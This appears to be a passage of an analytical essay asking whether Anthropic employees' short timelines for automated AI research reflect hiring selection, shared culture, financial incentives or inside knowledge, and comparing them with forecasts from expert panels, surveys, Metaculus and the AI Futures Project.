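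What staff learn from unreleased models could produce the same poll result. If the company hired without regard to beliefs, 20% of new staff would be believers, and if seeing the models then convinced 64% of the rest, the believers' share would again be 71%.

Selection can also bring in people who know more. Jack Clark spent about two years as a reporter printing out AI papers and plotting progress in vision, speech and video games, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). He noticed that fields with little in common were improving along similar exponential curves, and he went to work in AI because of it. A company that attracts people like him may therefore be getting better forecasters as well as more excited ones.

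### Telling selection from knowledge

A single poll can't separate these explanations, but they predict different things about how views change and how forecasts turn out.

| Evidence | Hiring selects believers | Colleagues persuade each other | Unreleased models inform staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views after joining | Stay the same | Shift gradually, in every department | Shift when a strong model arrives, mostly among its users |
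| Views after leaving | Stay the same | Drift back | Hold until the knowledge goes out of date |
| Accuracy of forecasts | Same as outside believers | Same as outside believers | Better than outside believers |

Anthropic could learn a lot by asking every new employee for a median date in their first week and again each year. It doesn't appear to have published such a survey. The closest to a first-week answer is Nicholas Carlini's essay on his wide error bars, which he published a week before he started. A second essay from him on the same questions would show whether working there had narrowed his error bars.

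Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role in 2022 and 2023. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) writes that the company's alignment research didn't add up for him, but that his colleagues were brilliant and he could not win any of the arguments, so he decided to be more open-minded: "I swallow my doubts." His doubts were about Anthropic's plans, and he mentions no date for automated AI R&D. He also warns that he is working from memory and describing only his own experience. Still, a poll at the time might well have counted him as agreeing with his colleagues, although he had not changed his mind or learned anything that answered his doubts.

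Former employees no longer depend on the company's approval, but they remember what they saw there. Jacob Coxon kept very short timelines after he resigned, which suggests that the mood of the office was not the only thing sustaining them. But he is one person, and he may have held them before he joined. Inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly after someone leaves. Vendrov has presumably seen no unreleased Anthropic model for three years.

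Accurate predictions are the best evidence of knowledge. The staff's record is short and mixed, with good forecasts about coding and some premature ones about office work. If AI advances quickly, everyone with short timelines will look knowledgeable, including people who have never worked in AI. The staff's forecasts would therefore be evidence of inside knowledge only if they were more accurate than those of equally bullish outsiders.

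### Founders and early hires

Selection at Anthropic began before the company existed. Clark recalled that he and Dario Amodei nearly always ended up on the same side of OpenAI's internal arguments, 字母榜 reports. He reasoned that he would spend half his time arguing if he stayed, but could spend all of it working if he left with people who thought as he did. Seven people who leave a company together after years of taking the same side will agree much more than seven colleagues picked at random, so their agreement about AI in 2026 is less surprising than it looks.

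The founders' disagreement with OpenAI's leaders was about safety more than timing. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left mainly because they felt those leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part.

Most of the founders' first hires came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Its followers came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers facing humanity. Two of the founders, Kaplan and Amodei, had similar interests long before the company existed. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells Kaplan's story of a car journey the two took as doctoral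 students, when they discussed how to investigate which charities do the most good.

People who believe advanced AI is centuries away rarely devote their careers to preventing a disaster from it. Anthropic recruited its early staff from people working to prevent such a disaster, so it mostly hired people who already thought powerful AI was plausible within their careers, though not necessarily by 2030.

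Vendrov recalls a lunch at which somebody said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something close to it. His teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, they changed the subject. So the early staff didn't all share this motive, though the first speaker had assumed they did.

Vendrov himself joined Anthropic for a more ordinary reason, which was influence. He chose it over a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team after a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. But the OpenAI offer shows that he was already in the small group of people who wanted to work on how AI should go.

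### The culture interview

According to Washington Post excerpts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), every candidate for a job at Anthropic has a culture interview, even for back-office and policy roles. The Post also reported that a hiring manager had texted one unsuccessful candidate that the interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

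In Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others recalled a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers have suggested questions but no fixed script. The article also quotes a post from the anonymous workplace site Blind. The poster had told the interviewer that they would not be happy with a stock price of zero, and thought the answer was poorly received.

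The question selects for people who take the danger seriously, whatever date they expect. A candidate who expects automated AI R&D in 2045 could answer it well, and one who expects it in 2027 but wants to get rich before then could fail. People who take the danger seriously tend to have shorter timelines, so the question probably makes the staff more likely to expect early dates, but much less than asking candidates for their timelines would.

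Candidates can also learn the expected answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching and practice interviews. The better known the question becomes, the less Anthropic can learn from it about the people who pass, so it may have been a stronger filter when few people had heard of it. But two former employees told Axios that it wasn't part of the process when they interviewed, and posts on Blind suggest it was in use by 2025. Anthropic may have introduced the question just as the company was attracting more applicants who cared about money.

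Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions" and says that the world is going through a technological revolution that could change the course of history. For non-technical jobs, the company looks for "a genuine interest in the mission". A sceptic who reads this might well apply somewhere else without the company ever knowing.

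According to the same page, about half the technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, which suggests that the company did not hire only from one small circle of AI researchers. But people new to a field are less likely to arrive with their own view of how fast it will move, and so more likely to adopt one from colleagues.

The process continues after someone accepts. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*). He wants to put pressure on rivals, but people who explain a decision to a disappointed recruiter also tend to become more attached to their reasons.

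### One source, many listeners

Amodei speaks to the whole staff twice a month, in talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", and writes long memos on Slack. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company, reported that his talks and memos had established a set of beliefs that staff treat as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time on the company's culture.

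The listed beliefs include no year, and people who talk to reporters about an employer's culture usually have strong feelings about it. But if staff do form their expectations partly from the same talks, then counting heads greatly overstates how much evidence their agreement provides. A standard formula from statistics shows by how much:

equivalent number of independent forecasters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

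Here *n* is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If ρ were 0.3, a thousand employees would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent forecasters, and hiring another four thousand would add almost nothing. Nobody has measured ρ at Anthropic. Errors are somewhat correlated in any group of experts who read the same papers, so the staff are unusual only if their correlation is higher.

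### Who leaves

Eighty percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The equivalent figures were 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta, according to TechRepublic, which cited research by the venture capital firm SignalFire.

Anthropic's 80% retention rate may not reflect shared conviction, since DeepMind kept almost as many people without Anthropic's reputation for it. With so few people leaving, the departure of doubters could have changed the mix of views only slightly. In the example above, 71% of staff are believers. If doubters leave at twice the rate of believers and 20% of staff leave in total, about 16% of believers and 31% of doubters go, raising believers' share of those who remain to 75%. Hiring had a much larger effect in the example, raising their share from 20% to 71%.

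虎嗅网's more recent *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026) puts voluntary departures even lower, at 1%. Money could easily explain a rate that low, because few people resign shortly before they can sell shares worth millions. Employees who have lost faith in the company, or never had any, are therefore probably still there and could be answering its polls.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected because Anthropic was the exciting new start-up. Its *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that 88% of candidates accept offers for technical jobs, compared with 95% for sales and marketing jobs. If belief in imminent AI were the main attraction, technical candidates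 would probably accept more often than sales and marketing candidates.

### Has growth diluted the early culture?

When Vendrov started, about forty people worked in the office. Pasricha writes in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that the company then grew from 85 employees to 300 in one year, apparently 2023. It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the share filing.

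At least 82% of the staff in September 2026 had therefore joined within the previous 21 months. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year, and many of the newcomers presumably build, sell or support its products. If 71% of the original 940 expected automated AI R&D by 2030 but only 35% of the newcomers did, about 41% of the whole company would expect it. A description of what Anthropic's staff believe based on its early years could now be wrong about most of them.

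A source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

The donation programme suggests that the culture has not disappeared. Anthropic matches each share that newer employees pledge to charity with one share, and each share that longer-serving employees pledge with three. About half of the staff take part, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which would be about 2,650 of 5,300 people. Even if all 940 people employed at the end of 2024 had stayed and joined the programme, the other 1,710 participants would be newcomers, so at least 39% of newcomers take part. Giving shares to charity doesn't show that someone expects superintelligence in 2028, and a generous match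 appeals to people of any opinion. But this level of participation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the newcomers came only for the money.

Dilution by newer hires also may not lengthen the staff's timelines by much. Someone who joined in 2022 with short timelines held an unusual opinion, while someone who joined in the summer of 2026 had probably watched AI do a good part of their previous job. The newcomers could expect nearly the same dates as the early staff for this more ordinary reason. Their agreement would then be slightly better evidence, since selection would explain less of it.

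### Are short timelines marketing?

A forecast that AI will soon do most office work is also a forecast of Anthropic's sales. The share filing describes a market of $40 trillion a year in mental labour, according to 虎嗅网. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Co-founder Tom Brown presented recursive self-improvement as a selling point of the listing, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026).

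The share price depends as much on when profits arrive as on how large they are. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year should pay about four times as much for profits that start in 2030 as for the same profits starting in 2040, because 1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, which would be a terrible decision if the important customers arrived in the 2040s. Investors are backing other companies on the same idea. The analyst Michael Spencer, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, noticed that the latest very large early investments had gone to start-ups built around self-improvement.

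A critic can argue, without accusing anyone of lying, that founders who sincerely expect AI soon raise more money and hire faster than founders who have doubts, so after a few years sincere believers lead the biggest companies whether or not they are right. This argument is hard to answer because evidence of the founders' sincerity doesn't refute it.

The claim that Anthropic's people made up their timelines to sell shares fails mainly because their views are older than their wealth. Clark was pressing his editors at Bloomberg to run AI stories in 2015, and fellow journalists wrote to warn him that leaving was the worst mistake of his life. In an internal memo in 2022, before Claude was on sale, Amodei put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. Reporters found the memo in court records years later. Both men were plainly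 worried or excited about AI before it made them wealthy. But the memo is about danger and Clark's early remarks don't predict a year, so neither proves that money has no influence on the founders' current forecasts.

Some people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price also take its expectations seriously. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, which suggests they see it as a real possibility rather than marketing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These examples are good evidence that shareholders aren't the only people who believe in the danger. They are weaker evidence about dates, because many of these critics come from the same community as Anthropic's early staff.

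Some employees ask for slower progress, which is a moderately strong counterargument. A slower industry would postpone the profits that support the share price, so the hundreds who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for something that could cost them money. But the statement asks for an option to slow everybody down, which would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone and could even protect its lead. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the share filing that the company would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its own, which is a small sacrifice.

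The founders' and staff's pledges to give away money are the weakest reply, despite their size. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and if the founders keep them, they will still have an average of about $4 billion each. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, by TechCrunch's estimate. The practice is old. When Anthropic hired Vendrov, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity, and he wasn't sure whether the job depended on saying yes.

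Pledges like these are decent evidence that many of the staff aren't motivated mainly by personal wealth. But donors still have a reason to talk up the company, because they also want their shares to be worth as much as possible. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, a longer-serving employee who gave one share and received the three-for-one match would send about $351 to charity, and that amount would double if the share price did. Coxon, by contrast, gave up any gain from a higher price when he resigned.

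## How forecasts from outside the company compare

Most forecasts from outside Anthropic are later than those of its staff, as they should be if hiring and money explain why the staff expect so much from AI so soon. But the gap depends heavily on the question's wording and the month it was asked, and some outsiders who follow AI closely now give dates as early as Clark's.

### Panels and surveys

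The best outside comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include more than 300 AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and about 60 superforecasters.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. The figures for superforecasters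 were 80% and 2047.

The experts gave AGI an 80% probability overall, with half of that falling by 2050, so their forecast implies a 40% chance by that year, not 50%. A quarter of the probability falls by 2039 and three-quarters by 2065, which implies chances of 20% and 60%. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057. These figures are rough because the typical answers to the two questions may come from different people.

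The closest match among Anthropic's staff is Sam Bowman's 2024 planning assumption that AI able to replace people in every remote job, if possible at all, would probably arrive this decade. Because his statement is also conditional, the fair comparison is with 2050, a gap of about twenty years. Kaplan's "most white-collar work" and Mann's economic Turing test are easier to meet, so comparing either with the panel's date would exaggerate the gap.

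Some of the twenty years comes from how the question was defined. AGI had to be on sale to count, so a system that Anthropic kept for its own research wouldn't qualify. Panelists were also predicting when their fellow panelists would agree that AGI existed, which could be years after it did.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than who answers it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the 1,714 people who answered the main question gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the date was 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart, more than three times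 the gap between Bowman and the panel.

People still quote that survey, but a newer one has replaced it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences answered similar questions. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the institute's panel, reports one result in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Claude and a mathematician solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, so the newer survey is also out of date, at least on mathematics.

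Anyone can submit forecasts to Metaculus, a prediction website. Between January 2022 and June 2025, its median forecast for when the first general AI system would be publicly announced moved from 2055 to 2033.

| Group | Asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 |
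| Metaculus users | June 2025 | First general AI system announced | 2033 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI makes human AI researchers unnecessary | 2027, without a slowdown |

### The AI Futures Project

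The closest outside match for Clark's forecast is the last row of the table, the AI Futures Project's forecast of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. Lifland and colleagues define this roughly as when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. On 10 November 2026, they all thought this would probably happen in 2027. Clark had similarly written in October that 2027 had become more likely than 2028.

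The group had disagreed much more in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives each author's median arrival date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070. Less than three months later, he thought a more demanding milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

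He changed his mind mainly because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

The agreement with Clark is less impressive than it looks because much of the evidence came from Anthropic. One of the group's simpler methods extrapolates from the company's figures on the share of its research that AI leads, and another extrapolates from staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity.

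The August post shows how much the staff's estimates can matter. It assumes that the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Kokotajlo thought coding uplift was 2, so the part above 1 had to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

If he had used the figure from Anthropic's April survey of its staff, a geometric mean of 4, it would have had to grow only from 3 to 19:

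log₂(19 / 3) × 5 months ≈ 13 months, or September 2027

Taking the staff's answers at face value instead of discounting them makes the forecast date eight months earlier, a small change compared with the twenty-year gap between Bowman's forecast and the panel's. The assumed doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, though Kokotajlo lengthened it out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

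### Whose forecasts have held up

The panel's short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, so its later dates are a weaker reason to doubt Anthropic's staff.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that there were only 15 hard problems, so the model had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

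The panel did no better on the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Mythos Preview was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or about five months at the rate METR reported in November for tasks completed half the time. The 80% figure could grow more slowly than that, but it would have to grow much more slowly for 2030 to be right.

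Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better, and AI company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd's rule would allow for a delay of several years in Clark's forecast. In May 2026, the end of 2028 was 32 months away, and three times as long would be May 2034. That date is only an illustration, because Todd's rule comes from short-range claims and Clark gave a probability instead of a promise. But even with that delay, the forecast would come true well before the panel's 2050.

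People with short timelines are not necessarily better forecasters. Epoch AI looked at a survey about progress in 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A year of rapidly rising benchmark scores would not prove a later forecast wrong, because someone can expect that rise and still think the benchmarks leave out most of what matters for human-level AI.

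### Company researchers and academics

Very few studies directly compare company researchers with other people. The closest is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. Most of those at the companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. The academics were more divided, and several thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

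The study sorts people by how clear they thought the path was, so it doesn't give the size of the gap in years. It is also small, as only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed. The interviewers found some of them through a training programme for AI safety researchers, who are more likely than most to have thought about the subject. The general review cites a related concern from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. The review doesn't give a figure for this bias either.

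The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Some company researchers described a selection effect, in which "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies. One former employee thought the main cause was seeing how fast things moved and watching each argument for a slowdown turn out to be false. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and gain from exaggerating.

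Academics also face social pressure. A PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of the culture. If academics find short timelines embarrassing to defend, their forecast dates may be too late, much as pressure within a company may make its staff's dates too early. The gap between the two groups' forecasts therefore doesn't measure the companies' bias alone.

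The four former company researchers had mixed views about the path. Their views may have drifted back after they left, or the doubters may have been the ones who left, but with only four people it is possible that neither explanation is right.

In a second small study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that the AI progress made from 2018 to 2024 would be repeated in two years, three times as fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the specialists' median as 20% and the superforecasters' as 8%. The estimate rose to 18% if AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects. This was presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the specialists' was already higher. So the two groups may have disagreed more about how soon AI would be that good than about what would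 happen next.

Neither group was chosen for working at Anthropic, but the career AI forecasters were two and a half times as confident as the other group. Interest in the subject may be enough to produce such a gap. In the main panel, however, the superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There is little sign that staff at Anthropic's rivals expect later dates than its own staff do, as they should if Anthropic's hiring and internal talks were the main cause of its staff's short timelines. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the panel's results with industry leaders' forecasts of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told 80,000 Hours that many people at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind expected something like *AI 2027*, though opinions varied a lot within each company.

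OpenAI has sometimes made bolder claims about current AI than Anthropic has. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, while OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of it in existing systems, as *RSI Is the New AGI* reports. OpenAI may have been using the term loosely. Its president, Greg Brockman, had said in April that AI wrote or helped write about 80% of the company's code, close to Anthropic's figure for May.

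Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Zhao commented that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, but neither of them gave a year there.

Google DeepMind is a better comparison than OpenAI, because it developed separately and belongs to a company that made its money from advertising. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies hire many of the same people. However, nobody has published a poll of DeepMind's ordinary staff, and the best evidence about their forecasts is Kokotajlo's impression.

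Staff at all three companies hold similar views, which suggests that Anthropic's culture interview and Amodei's talks are not the main reason its staff agree. That leaves causes the companies share: they recruit people who are excited about AI, they need investors, and their staff use models that outsiders haven't seen. The first two would make the staff's agreement weaker evidence for their forecasts, and the third would make it stronger.

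### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

The strongest opposing position accepts much of what Anthropic's staff say about AI itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and announce a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will.

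They chart views about AI on two axes, how seriously a person takes AI's potential and how seriously that person takes the obstacles between a new ability and its effect on society. They think many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years. The three authors want to take both seriously.

For example, suppose an AI can read scans better than any radiologist from January 2028. A hospital still has to buy it, connect it to old software, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff, and a regulator may want a trial first. If all this takes six years, releasing the AI a year earlier means the hospital starts using it at most a year earlier, and making it twice as clever may not help at all.

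Clark and Mann both expected society to absorb AI slowly, so they would agree with much of this. Clark's 60% estimate is about work inside an AI company, so automated AI R&D could arrive in 2028 without contradicting what Kapoor and his colleagues say about hospitals.

Outside forecasts about employment contradict those of some Anthropic staff. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expected jobs to change radically. In 2024, Avital Balwit of Anthropic thought her working life might end within about three years. Her colleague Trenton Bricken expected companies to automate white-collar work by May 2030 even if AI stopped improving, because they would save so much on salaries. Kapoor and his colleagues would expect slow organisations to miss much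 of that saving for years. Employment figures for 2030 should show whose forecasts were closer.

So far the figures support the sceptics. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though AI's abilities far exceeded their predictions. But adoption was slightly faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

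Their argument is weaker against forecasts of danger. Slow procurement delays people who want to use AI, but it wouldn't necessarily delay an AI system acting against them. Kapoor and his colleagues address this separately by arguing that society should become more resilient and not rely on alignment alone.

They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. This could delay automated AI R&D, because choosing research questions is an open-ended task. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, expects laboratories to face a different obstacle, shortages of data and computing power. Both objections count directly against Clark's date, unlike the argument about hospitals.

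### Who has moved

Since 2024, outsiders' forecasts have mostly moved closer to those of Anthropic's staff. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasters who have published more than one date for roughly the same event. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but several moved them later during 2025, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community and Amodei himself. All the tracked forecasters who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

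The panel's views have changed less. Its members rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among the superforecasters, who were not chosen for their interest in AI, rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their position, but only on one part of their argument. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offered an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. By July 2026 Narayanan said this framework held unless something like recursive self-improvement broke it. He had not changed his mind about how slowly organisations adapt.

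Outsiders' forecasts moved towards the staff's short timelines as evidence came in. Selection alone wouldn't explain that shift, which suggests that the people Anthropic attracted were at least partly right about the direction of AI. It doesn't show that they had secret knowledge, because they could have been right from the start based on public information.

Nor does a remaining gap show that one side is ignoring the evidence. Take the earlier example, in which 71% of a company's staff but only 20% of qualified researchers expected automated AI R&D by 2030, and treat those shares as the probabilities that a typical insider and outsider give it. Suppose both then see results that are four times as likely if it is coming by 2030 as if it isn't:

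Outsider: (0.20 × 4) / (0.20 × 4 + 0.80) = 50%

Insider: (0.71 × 4) / (0.71 × 4 + 0.29) ≈ 91%

After learning the same thing, the outsider's forecast has moved by 30 percentage points and the insider's by 20, but the two are still 41 points apart.
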